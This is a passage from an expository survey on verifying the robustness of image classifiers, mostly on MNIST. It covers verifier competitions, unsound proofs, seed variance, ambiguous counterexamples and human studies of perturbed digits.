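A network can improve on one of the two summary numbers while getting worse on the other. A version of LeNet had a frequency of 7.15% and a severity of 12.4 grey levels. Two rounds of training on counterexamples from the new attack lowered the frequency to 5.03% and the severity to 11.7, which means that fewer images had counterexamples, but those counterexamples were on average slightly closer to the original images.

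Robust accuracy depends on correct labels, since an image that f already mislabels counts as a failure. Of the 4.38% failure rate that Tjeng and colleagues report, 1.89 percentage points come from such images. The other 2.49 points come from images that the network labels correctly but that have a counterexample nearby, so the prediction-change risk is between 2.49% and 4.38%. At ε = 0.4, over half of the 48.98% failure rate comes from images that are mislabeled even without perturbation.

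Other papers, such as *SART*, first use the labels to select the images that f classifies correctly, and test only those. Measured that way, the network with 95.62% robust accuracy would score about 97.5%, because the 1.89% of images it mislabels would be excluded from the total. Two robustness figures for MNIST are comparable only if misclassified images are counted the same way in both.

None of these measures records what digit a counterexample shows, so they can't tell whether it is a real error.

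### Recent results

The highest robust accuracies that Tjeng and colleagues proved on MNIST are 97.26% at ε = 0.1 and 75.81% at ε = 0.3. Both are for the same architecture, which has 48,064 ReLUs and was trained to keep a provable bound on its worst-case errors low. These figures date from before 2020 and are a lower bound on what is possible now. On CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 2/255, the best network they tested had a proved robust accuracy of 49.8%, while Ladner and colleagues list a recent one with 66.0%. Results on MNIST have probably improved too, particularly at ε = 0.3, where there was more room.

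Newer verifiers can narrow the results to within a few images. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares a new verifier with α,β-CROWN on 300 MNIST images at ε = 0.2. It uses four networks trained with different methods, all for ε = 0.3.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by the new verifier | PGD finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
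| IBP | 99.00% | 81.67% | 83.33% | 86.00% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.67% | 87.33% | 88.33% | 90.00% |
| DeepPoly | 98.00% | 86.67% | 88.00% | 90.33% |
| Dual-WK | 82.00% | 61.00% | 61.67% | 62.67% |

The exact robust accuracy on these images is between the values in the last two columns. For the IBP network, eight of the 300 images remain undecided. The network with the highest ordinary accuracy is less robust than the CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly networks. Its robust accuracy is at most 86.00%, which is below what the new verifier proves for either of them.

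*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the annual competition that year. Eleven took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN won, narrowly ahead of Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

CORA, one of the 2026 benchmarks, uses networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, trained in three ways on MNIST and two sets of photographs. It has 180 tasks, with a limit of about 30 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 152 tasks, with 25 proofs and 127 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs PGD and then tries bound propagation without branching, solved 147, with 21 proofs and 126 counterexamples. The more elaborate methods made little difference here because most tasks had a counterexample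 that PGD could find.

Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists of synthetic tasks with counterexamples deliberately hidden from attacks like PGD. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and SuperSimple found none, so an attack that works well on ordinary networks can fail completely on networks built to defeat it.

### When a proof is wrong

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the classifier f on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder, and the program that produced the claim may have a bug.

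Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this on an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes largely cancel out, so the network should have been about as robust as before. But with the small weights, the earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues greatly underestimated how fast the scores could change. It certified 98.42% of the test images as both correctly classified and robust at a straight-line distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust.

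Rounding can also cause errors. A verifier's proof usually applies to exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of every operation. When a margin is extremely close to zero, the order of operations can decide which label gets the highest score. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, one proving the original property and the other refuting a slightly relaxed version.

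Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers run it through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. The organisers eventually want tools to submit proofs that a separate program can check.

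### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Changing the seed makes little difference to accuracy on MNIST but can greatly affect how much a verifier can prove. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks that differed only in the seed, stopping each once it passed 99.4% accuracy. They gave α,β-CROWN five minutes to prove local robustness around each of the first 100 test images. As in the two-pixel example, they measured robustness against the network's own answer, not the stored label.

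The accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. The share of images with a proof varied far more:

| ε | Average share proved | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The choice of images can't explain these differences, because every network was tested on the same 100. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves. Networks with many proofs in one half had many in the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966 at each ε. The seed therefore produced consistent differences between the networks. On a second dataset, pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

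However, an image without a proof may have no counterexample. An ε of 0.007 is less than two grey levels. On their version of LeNet, Bastani and colleagues found counterexamples for only 7.15% of images at an ε more than ten times as large. Their search could have missed some, and the networks differ, but it seems unlikely that nearly half of the images in the newer experiment have counterexamples at 0.007. α,β-CROWN probably timed out on most of the unproved images. If so, the seed mainly affects how easy a network is to verify and has much less effect on how stable its answers are.

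Le and Cao compare this variation with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on provable robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is a good reason to train several networks before claiming that a method works better. It is weaker evidence that the published gains were luck, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas many of the papers used networks trained to be easier to verify, whose results may vary less from seed to seed.

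### A prize for a bound without labels

A global bound applies to every possible image, while local robustness covers only small balls around chosen images. For the two-pixel network, a global bound is easy to find. The slopes of the margin are 1 and −3 with both ReLUs on, 2 and −2 with only the first on, −1 and −1 with only the second on, and zero with both off. The absolute values of the two slopes add up to at most 4, so changing each pixel by at most ε changes the margin by at most 4ε for any image.

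Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing researcher at Anthropic, doubted that anyone could prove even a trivial global bound for a large trained network. He offered $1,000 for a proof of how much the probability a network assigns to any digit can change between two images that differ only in the last bit of one pixel (one grey level). The network had to be an EfficientNet, a type designed for photographs, with at least 99% accuracy on MNIST. Entrants could choose the weights, but the proof could not involve running the network or any equivalent calculation. The deadline was the end of 2022. The missing definition of a digit was not an obstacle, because the bound does not depend on correct labels.

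One respondent suggested multiplying the limits for each layer to get an overall bound. On the two-pixel network, this gives 6ε instead of 4ε. Hatfield-Dodds replied that the proof had to cover the rounded arithmetic that computers use, and offered half the prize for a nontrivial bound.

Another respondent proposed setting the weights of the first layers so that rounding turns every pixel value up to 127 into exactly 0 and every higher value into 1. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing the last digit of a value never moves it across this threshold. The rest of the network would then receive the same black-and-white image before and after the change, and the largest possible change in probability would be zero. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so accuracy would probably stay above 99%.

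Hatfield-Dodds said he would be happy to pay if this worked, but that it had little in common with the safety proofs he cared about. The respondent planned to write the code when he had time, and the discussion ended without a finished proof or an award.

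## Counterexamples that are not mistakes

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta et al., 2025) includes an MNIST test image that is labeled 0 but also looks like a 6. The tested network classifies it as a 0, but the verifier α,β-CROWN found an almost identical image that the network classifies as a 6, so the network is not locally robust around the original image. But a person could also reasonably call the second image a 6. Prediction-change risk and corrupted-instance risk both count this as a failure, although it is hard to say what the network did wrong.

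The change did not turn a 0 into a 6. No pixel moved by more than 0.05, and the original image was already ambiguous.

### An oracle that can return several labels

Afzal and colleagues replace the single correct label c(x) with an oracle O that returns a set of acceptable labels. For a clear 7, O(x) = {7}. For the 0 that looks like a 6, O(x) = {0, 6}. A counterexample x′ is then

- a false positive if f(x′) is in O(x′), and
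- a true positive if f(x′) is not in O(x′).

"Positive" means the verifier reported a failure. Like error-region risk, both conditions apply to the changed image, but they allow more than one right answer.

Ideally the oracle would be a person, but there were thousands of counterexamples, so Afzal and colleagues used an ensemble of nine MNIST classifiers and accepted any label that at least three of them predicted. If five classifiers predict 4 and four predict 9, both labels are acceptable, but if the split is seven to two, only 4 is. When no label gets three votes, the threshold drops to two, and if no label gets two, the ensemble returns the single most confident prediction.

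They tested three networks with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs, none trained for robustness. For each network, they ran α,β-CROWN on about 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST images, at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05 (roughly 8 and 13 grey levels).

| Layers | ε | Counterexamples | False positives according to the ensemble | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 695 | 48 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 881 | 49 | 5.6% |
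| 4 | 0.03 | 340 | 30 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 584 | 33 | 5.7% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 313 | 16 | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 507 | 14 | 2.8% |
| All | | 3,320 | 190 | 5.7% |

The paper gives 6.9% as its figure for MNIST, but that is the result for the first row only.

Raising ε from 0.03 to 0.05 increased the number of counterexamples from 1,348 to 1,972, but the number of false positives hardly changed (94 and 96). This is probably because ambiguous digits already fail at the smaller ε, so the larger one mostly adds failures on clear digits.

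If so, the share of false positives depends heavily on how fragile the network is. The two-layer network has a nearby counterexample for 70% of the images at ε = 0.03, so real mistakes greatly outnumber false positives. A network that was stable on clear digits would have far fewer counterexamples, and ambiguous digits could account for a large share of them. For a perfect classifier, every counterexample would be a false positive.

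### Checking the ensemble by eye

Afzal and colleagues themselves also looked at the 695 counterexamples for the two-layer network at ε = 0.03 and disagreed with the ensemble on 57 of them.

| | Reasonable answer, by eye | Mistake, by eye | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble accepts the answer | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Ensemble rejects the answer | 44 | 603 | 647 |
| Total | 79 | 616 | 695 |

The manual check therefore raises the number of false positives from 48 to 79, or 11.4% of the counterexamples. The paper reports 12.86%, which is inconsistent with both the counts and its own true-positive share of 88.63%. A similar check on one CIFAR-10 network gives 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples, or 5.7%. Afzal and colleagues suggest that MNIST has the higher rate because many digits resemble more than one label, while the objects in CIFAR-10 are more distinct.

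The ensemble missed 44 of the 79 reasonable answers, perhaps partly because six of its nine classifiers were trained for robustness. That training relies on truth proximity, so these classifiers will tend to vote against a new label even when it is reasonable.

In the 13 opposite cases, at least three classifiers made the same mistake as the tested network. All of them learned from MNIST, so their labels are not independent evidence. The three classifiers with ordinary training are also just enough to make a label acceptable without the others.

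The manual check is better evidence than the votes, but it covers only one of the six MNIST settings, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between reviewers. If the reviewers saw the network's answer beside each image, they may have accepted readings they would not have thought of themselves.

### Searching for a worse counterexample

A verifier may find a harmless counterexample even if the same ball contains a real mistake. Afzal and colleagues therefore changed the search by first using the ensemble to determine which labels were acceptable for the original image, and then using α,β-CROWN to look for a nearby image with any other label.

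One example is a 7 that could pass for a 1. The ordinary search finds a nearby image that the network reasonably reads as a 1. The restricted search finds another nearby image that the network reads as an 8, which is not a reasonable answer.

For the two-layer network at ε = 0.03, the number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and the number with a proof rose from 294 to 307. People judged 22 of the 682 new counterexamples (3.2%) to be false positives and the other 660 to be mistakes. So at least 660 of the original 695 images, or 95%, have a real mistake nearby. These include at least 44 of the 79 images whose first counterexample was a false positive.

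An individual counterexample is thus a less reliable sign of a mistake than the verdict that an image has a counterexample somewhere in its ball. This matters to a researcher who retrains a network on counterexamples, because each one needs to be a real mistake. It matters less for the share of images with a proof, which changes only from 29.6% to 30.9% here.

The restricted search still relies on a form of truth proximity, because it applies the original image's acceptable labels to the whole ball. This assumption is fairly safe at ε = 0.03 but would be much less safe at ε = 0.3.

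### Top-k and affinity robustness

Other researchers have tried to allow for ambiguity in the definition of robustness itself, without an oracle. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) starts from top-k accuracy, a common measure that counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the k highest-scoring labels. The obvious equivalent for robustness requires the set of k highest-scoring labels to stay the same throughout the ball.

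Requiring the top two labels to stay the same can be stricter than local robustness. Suppose a classifier gives a clear 7 a score of 10 for 7, 4.1 for 1, 4.0 for 9 and less for everything else. A small change to the image may move 9 ahead of 1. The answer is still 7, but the top two labels have changed from {7, 1} to {7, 9}, so the image fails the requirement.

Leino and Fredrikson's solution is relaxed top-K robustness. An image passes if the set of top k labels stays the same for at least one k from 1 to K. The clear 7 passes with k = 1. An ambiguous digit that scores 6.0 for 4, 5.9 for 9 and below 2 for the rest can pass with k = 2, since 4 and 9 remain the top two even if they swap places. They also define affinity robustness, in which the unchanged set must lie within a group of labels listed in advance as acceptable to confuse.

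A program can check both properties without knowing the correct label, which Leino and Fredrikson consider essential. They criticise an earlier definition that required the correct label to stay among the top k, because nobody could use that definition on new images.

Their best example is a set of satellite pictures in which a "highway" image may also show a river or a field. A network trained for ordinary robustness could not certify 39% of the highway images. A network trained for the relaxed version with K = 3 certified 72% of those. They left out MNIST because it has few classes, which do not overlap in this way.

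Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) tested these definitions on MNIST in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*. They used 15 images with the same three networks and values of ε as in the false-positive study, which gave 90 tasks for ordinary robustness.

| Definition | Counterexample found | Proved | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 20.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
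| Top-2 | 23.4% | 68.1% | 8.5% |
| Relaxed top-2 | 10.0% | 82.2% | 7.8% |
| Affinity | 17.8% | 78.9% | 3.3% |

Top-2 robustness fails more often than local robustness, as the example of the clear 7 suggests it could. There are too few images for the exact percentages to mean much. In the false-positive study, α,β-CROWN proved local robustness in only 28% of cases on the same networks.

Relaxed top-2 robustness halves the failures, but the ones it removes may not all be harmless. A network that confuses even clear 4s with 9s can pass if 4 and 9 always get the two highest scores. The definition depends only on the network's scores, so it can't distinguish an ambiguous digit from a clear one that the network classifies unreliably.

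Affinity robustness allows the network to confuse only labels in the same group, but someone has to choose the groups. For the MNIST experiment, Afzal, Akshay and colleagues grouped 0 with 8, 4 with 9, and 1 with 7 and 9. Elsewhere in the paper, they illustrate the idea with a different list that groups 4 with 8 but not 9. A 4 with a counterexample that the network classifies as a 9 could pass under the first list but fails under the second. The groups also apply to every image, however clearly the digit is written, whereas the ensemble's acceptable labels depend on the image.

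### Ignoring low-confidence answers

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues also define a version of robustness that uses confidence, meaning the probability that the network assigns to its own answer. For a chosen threshold τ, every image x′ in the ball must meet at least one of two conditions:

f(x′) = f(x), or the confidence in f(x′) is below τ.

The idea is that a network should have low confidence near the border between two digits, so a low-confidence change in the predicted digit there is not a concern.

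Networks compute these probabilities with exponentials, which most verifiers can't handle directly. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues therefore use the gap between the two highest scores. For τ = 80%, the threshold is −ln(100/80 − 1), or about 1.39. If the gap is smaller than this, the confidence must be below 80%, and the verifier can ignore the change. If the gap is larger, the confidence may still be as low as 31%, because the remaining probability can be spread over nine other digits. A proof is therefore valid, but the verifier may report some changes as counterexamples even though the definition would allow them.

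A larger problem is that low confidence doesn't necessarily mean that an image is ambiguous. None of the original MNIST images in these tests reached 57% confidence, and one correctly classified 7 got only 23%. With a threshold of 80%, most changes of answer on these networks, including changes on clear digits, would probably not count as mistakes under the definition. Conversely, a network can be confident and wrong. After a small change, a road-sign network classified an 80 km/h limit as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence.

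Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all ten scores by 10 leaves every label the same but pushes the confidence towards 100%. Two classifiers that always give the same labels can therefore get different results under this definition.

Confidence also helps define robustness over all possible images, which no useful classifier can have in the ordinary sense. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires a stable answer only where the highest score exceeds the next highest by at least δ. The smallest δ for which this requirement holds measures the classifier's robustness. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) likewise ignores changes in the answer near a decision boundary if the confidence is low.

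*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) is more permissive and counts a failure only when the classifier gives two nearby images different labels, both with high confidence. If it labels one image a 3 with high confidence and its neighbour a 1 with low confidence, the pair passes.

### Generated tests that change the digit

Software testers have the same problem with programs that generate test images. Many of these programs have no strict limit on how far a pixel may change. They alter an image with a known label until the classifier assigns it a different one, then report a misclassification on the assumption that the correct label hasn't changed.

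*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) tested that assumption with 220 human assessors, using MNIST and two sets of photographs. For MNIST, five programs each started from the digit 5 and produced 100 images that a version of LeNet misclassified. Two people looked at each image and chose a digit or "not a handwritten digit". Riccio and Tonella left out any image that only one of the two considered a digit.

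| Program | What it changes | Judged to be a digit | Of those, still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | brightness and patches of pixels | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz | pixel noise | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad | the code from which a generative network draws the image | 100% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations | the first layers of a generative network | 99% | 54% |
| DeepJanus | the outline of the strokes | 100% | 93% |

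The assessors agreed on 478 of the 500 images and confirmed roughly 360 of them as 5s. People therefore disagreed with the expected label in about a quarter of the reported misclassifications. Some of these may still be mistakes. If a 5 has turned into a 6 and the classifier labels it a 3, the classifier is wrong, but the study counts this the same way as a correct answer of 6.

The high figure for DLFuzz supports truth proximity for slight pixel noise, but only for 5s, and DLFuzz did not search for changes that mislead people. The two programs based on generative networks did much worse because they can redraw the whole digit. Their images look like real handwriting but often show a different digit.

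Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic checks of whether an image belongs with the training data. On the DeepXplore images, one check accepted all 18 that people had rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 that people had accepted. MNIST backgrounds are uniform, so faint background noise was enough to make the check reject a readable digit. Neither check tests whether the label has stayed the same.

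*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 364 assessors, found an even higher rate of doubtful failures. Three generative models with the larger of two step sizes produced 282 reported misclassifications on MNIST. Both assessors saw a digit in 175 of these, and only 90 (32% of the 282) also kept the original label. The search favors any image that lowers the expected digit's score relative to the others, so it can succeed by turning a 4 into a real 9 as well as by finding a 4 that the classifier misreads.

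*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) keeps generated images closer to typical ones by moving each image's code towards the average code. At the best setting, people accepted 20 of 25 MNIST test cases, up from 11, but the accepted images were less varied. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets assessors answer "unsure" when asked whether an image has kept its label, and reports the share of such answers separately.

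## Proven robustness that hides mistakes

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the digit has changed. A verifier never reports this failure, because local robustness requires the answer to stay the same throughout the ball. Tramèr and colleagues studied images that expose it, which they call invariance adversarial examples. If f classifies a test image x correctly, an invariance adversarial example x′ meets three conditions:

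- x′ is within ε of x.
- f(x′) = f(x).
- c(x′) is a digit other than c(x).

The third condition excludes images that no longer show any digit. Without the first condition, invariance adversarial examples would be trivial to find. If f mislabels some 3 as an 8, that 3 would count as one for every 8 in the test set.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, gives a simple example. Its classifier turns every pixel above 0.5 black and every other pixel white, then passes the result to a neural network. If a 1 is drawn in pure black on pure white, changing its pixels by less than 0.5 cannot alter what the network receives, so the classifier is provably robust around this image at ε = 0.45. But adding grey strokes with a value of 0.45 can make the 1 look like a 4 to a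 person. The network still receives the original image and classifies it as a 1.

### Making the altered images

Tramèr and colleagues made their images without using any particular classifier, because human labels are expensive and they wanted to test many classifiers on the same set. For the L∞ distance, their program works as follows:

1. Pick a random test image and a target digit that it might be turned into. For a 1, the target is always a 7 or a 4.
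2. Take the training images of the target digit and make many versions of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These changes should not affect the label.
3. Find the version closest to the test image.
4. Move every pixel of the test image towards the matching pixel of that version, by at most ε.

At ε = 0.3, a pixel that is white in the test image and black in the target rises from 0 to 0.3, and a pixel that differs by only 0.2 takes the target's value. The result might be a 1 with a faint 7 lined up behind it.

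A second program limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It finds the nearest version of any other digit and groups the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 into clusters. It then tries every combination of clusters to drop the ones that don't matter. A separate network scores how much each result looks like the new digit. The successful images differ from the originals in 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average.

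One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on each change.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The labellers were careful, as they all gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two.

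| Images | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Few pixels changed, by program | 55% |
| ε = 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Jacobsen and colleagues also give the 21% figure in a table, but their text says that people reached 70% agreement on a new digit for 14 of the 100 images and on the original digit for 74. The table probably counts every image for which the most common answer was a new digit, even if fewer than 70% of people chose it.

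Editing by hand was hardly better than the program at ε = 0.3 but far better at ε = 0.4. This is probably because the old digit still stands out at ε = 0.3, while at ε = 0.4 a person who chooses the right pixels can make the new strokes look almost as dark as the old ones.

### A valid proof and a false assumption

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network from *Towards stable and efficient training of verifiably robust neural networks* (2019). The network has a certified robust accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. This means that for at least 87% of the test images, it provably returns the original label for every image in the ball.

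| Altered images at ε = 0.4 | People's label changed | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

(The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%.) The network returned the original label for 96% of the program-generated images, so it did very well by the usual measure. On the handmade images, its labels matched people's about as often as random guesses would.

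A network that never changed its answer would get the same scores, because if people see a new digit in 37% of the images, it can agree with them on at most the other 63%, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The tested network was therefore doing what its training and its proof required.

The proof is mathematically correct, and only the assumption of truth proximity was false. If people read an image in the ball as a different digit from the one at its center, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it.

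These figures also give a rough estimate of how common such mistakes are. The proof covers at least 87% of the test images, and a person could change the digit within the ball for about 88% of them. Both hold for at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of the images, and the network is wrong somewhere in the ball around each of these. Its corrupted-instance risk is therefore at most 13%, while its error-region risk is about 75% or more. The 75% is uncertain because the 88% comes from only 50 handmade images and could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction.

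### Whether robust networks agree with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues also compared several networks on the program-generated images. The table shows how often each network agreed with people, alongside its ordinary robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under attack, scored against the original labels. ABS is a classifier that Schott and colleagues designed to be robust, and Binary-ABS is a version that first turns the image black and white.

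| Network | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Trained against PGD at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The network with ordinary training has no robust accuracy, yet it agreed with people most often on the images for which people's label changed, which are the only ones the agreement figures count. A network that always keeps its answer must score zero on these images, while one that changes its answer easily has some chance of being right. The robust networks may well have agreed with people more often on the images that still showed the original digit. The comparison therefore shows that robust networks miss real changes, but not that they classify altered digits worse overall.

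The samples are also small. The 33% at ε = 0.3 is seven of the 21 images counted. In the 2019 paper, a different network with ordinary training got none of the successful L∞ images right, and neither did most of the robust networks. Tramèr and colleagues have better evidence from a series of networks that differed only in the ε used in training, which ranged from 0 to 0.4. The larger this ε, the less often the network agreed with people about the changed digits.

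In this series, training for robustness did harm even at perturbation sizes where it gave little protection. The network trained at ε = 0.2 resisted ordinary attacks at ε = 0.3 on only 6% of images. But when changes of ε = 0.3 or more made people see a different digit, it still agreed with them less often than a network with ordinary training did.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern on MNIST when they tested their own network on handmade images from the 2020 study. Training against PGD at ε = 0.3 raised the network's robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its agreement with people on the handmade images from 80.0% to 57.9%.

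### Overly robust features

A network can ignore changes that alter the digit and still do well on the test set, partly because images of different digits in the data are rarely close enough for this to cause an error. Yang and colleagues found that even at ε = 0.4, the ball around a test image doesn't overlap the ball around any training image of another digit.

The network must also have some way to classify new digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the data contain overly robust features. A feature is any quantity that a program can compute from an image. It is overly robust if it predicts the label in the dataset and still indicates that label after the image has changed enough to alter the correct label.

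Their example is the number of pixels above 0.5. In handwriting generally, this number should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since it depends on the pen and on how large the person writes. In MNIST it predicts the label 8 fairly well, presumably because every digit was scaled to the same box and an 8 needs more ink than most. Perturbations of up to ε = 0.4 also hardly change it, because most MNIST pixels are too close to black or white to cross 0.5. A person who turns an 8 into a 3 with faint strokes and partial erasing may leave the count almost the same.

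A small mathematical model makes the argument exact. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂:

- x₁ is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct label.
- x₂ is 1 or −1. Among all the inputs that could occur, its sign matches the label only slightly more than half the time. In the dataset, which researchers have cleaned by removing unusual cases, it matches about 95% of the time.

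A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ is right for 95% of the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 alters its answer, so its robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is also 95%. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ flips the correct label, so this classifier is wrong somewhere in the ε-ball around every input. A classifier that returns the sign of x₁ is always right, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is zero, so choosing between the two by robust accuracy would favor the one that makes mistakes.

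The MNIST digits went through similar cleaning, which made them easier to classify but may also have created shortcuts that fail on other handwriting.

### Smaller changes and better training

The simplest reply is to use a smaller ε. Truth proximity is then a safer assumption for a proof, and the 2020 study reports no digits that people read differently after perturbation at ε = 0.1.

Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks trained for robustness below ε = 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the digits that people saw change. Those digits are outside the ε = 0.1 ball, so they don't contradict a proof at that ε. But the result suggests that the training made the networks less responsive to real changes in the digit, including changes the proof doesn't cover.

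Choosing one ε that is safe for every image is also difficult. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so an ε that is safe for one test image may be too large for another. Nobody can expect a different distance measure to remove this problem, because a measure that always matched the correct labels would amount to a perfect classifier.

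A second reply is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images that should keep the same labels. Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the digits, attacked them within the ε-ball, and trained networks on the results. This makes it harder for a network to rely on features that depend on how MNIST was centred. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as ε grew, as expected if some images in the ball really show other digits. The networks also agreed with people more often about changed digits, but those trained at large ε still did worse than an ordinary network.

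Rauter and colleagues tried training directly on invariance adversarial examples. They generated 500 with the program from the 2020 study and asked ten people to label them. A network trained on these images together with ordinary adversarial examples had a robust accuracy of 79.0%, and its labels matched people's on 71.0% of the handmade images. Compared with the network trained only against PGD, its robust accuracy was about ten points lower and its agreement with people about thirteen points higher.

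People had to assign the labels. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on images labeled by the program, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when people labeled the images. Human labeling makes the method expensive, and 500 images cover very few of the ways a digit can change.

### Evidence from photographs

MNIST may be a special case. Jacobsen and colleagues suspect that some highly robust classifiers only fit its peculiarities. But Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only vision dataset on which researchers could make networks robust to large changes. They predicted that the same conflict would appear on other datasets once training improved.

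Training on CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs, shows signs of the conflict at larger ε. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues report in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) that attacks at ε = 16/255 partly change what a picture seems to show, and those at 32/255 often change it completely. In one example at 16/255, a frog starts to look like a deer, but standard training still requires the answer "frog". Raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard training against PGD lowered ordinary accuracy from 81% to 65%.

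Addepalli and colleagues therefore let the network's answer move partway towards the new class when the change is large. They have no human labels for the altered pictures, so they use the network's own predictions instead. They reason that changes that mislead a robust network also tend to look like the other class to people. The resulting networks had better robust accuracy at both values of ε, but robust accuracy does not measure whether they agree with people.

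In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) visually checked CIFAR-10 images attacked at the usual ε of 8/255. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, then a record, and failed on the other 2,629 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence.

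By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original object. About 280 of these (39%) were deceptive, because most of the people gave them the same new label as the network. Robust accuracy still counts the network's label as an error on these images, so a network that kept the original label would have scored higher despite being wrong in most people's judgement.

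Deceptive images make up nearly 3% of the 10,000 images in the test set, and invalid images of all kinds make up about 7%. The true share of pictures that can change within 8/255 is probably higher, since the attack was designed to find changes that mislead the network, and nobody checked the 7,371 images on which it failed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, close to the limit they predict for networks given unlimited data and computing power. These figures are rough because they rely on the judgments of three people, all from the team.

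Fort (2025) gives a smaller demonstration in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort attacked a robust classifier for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, using changes no larger than 8/255. At a lecture, he showed the audience two of the resulting images with a short list of possible labels. Most people saw a road in the image that had originally shown a house, and a mountain in the one that had shown the sea. Two chosen images can't show how common this is, but they refute the claim that a change of 8/255 can never alter what people see.

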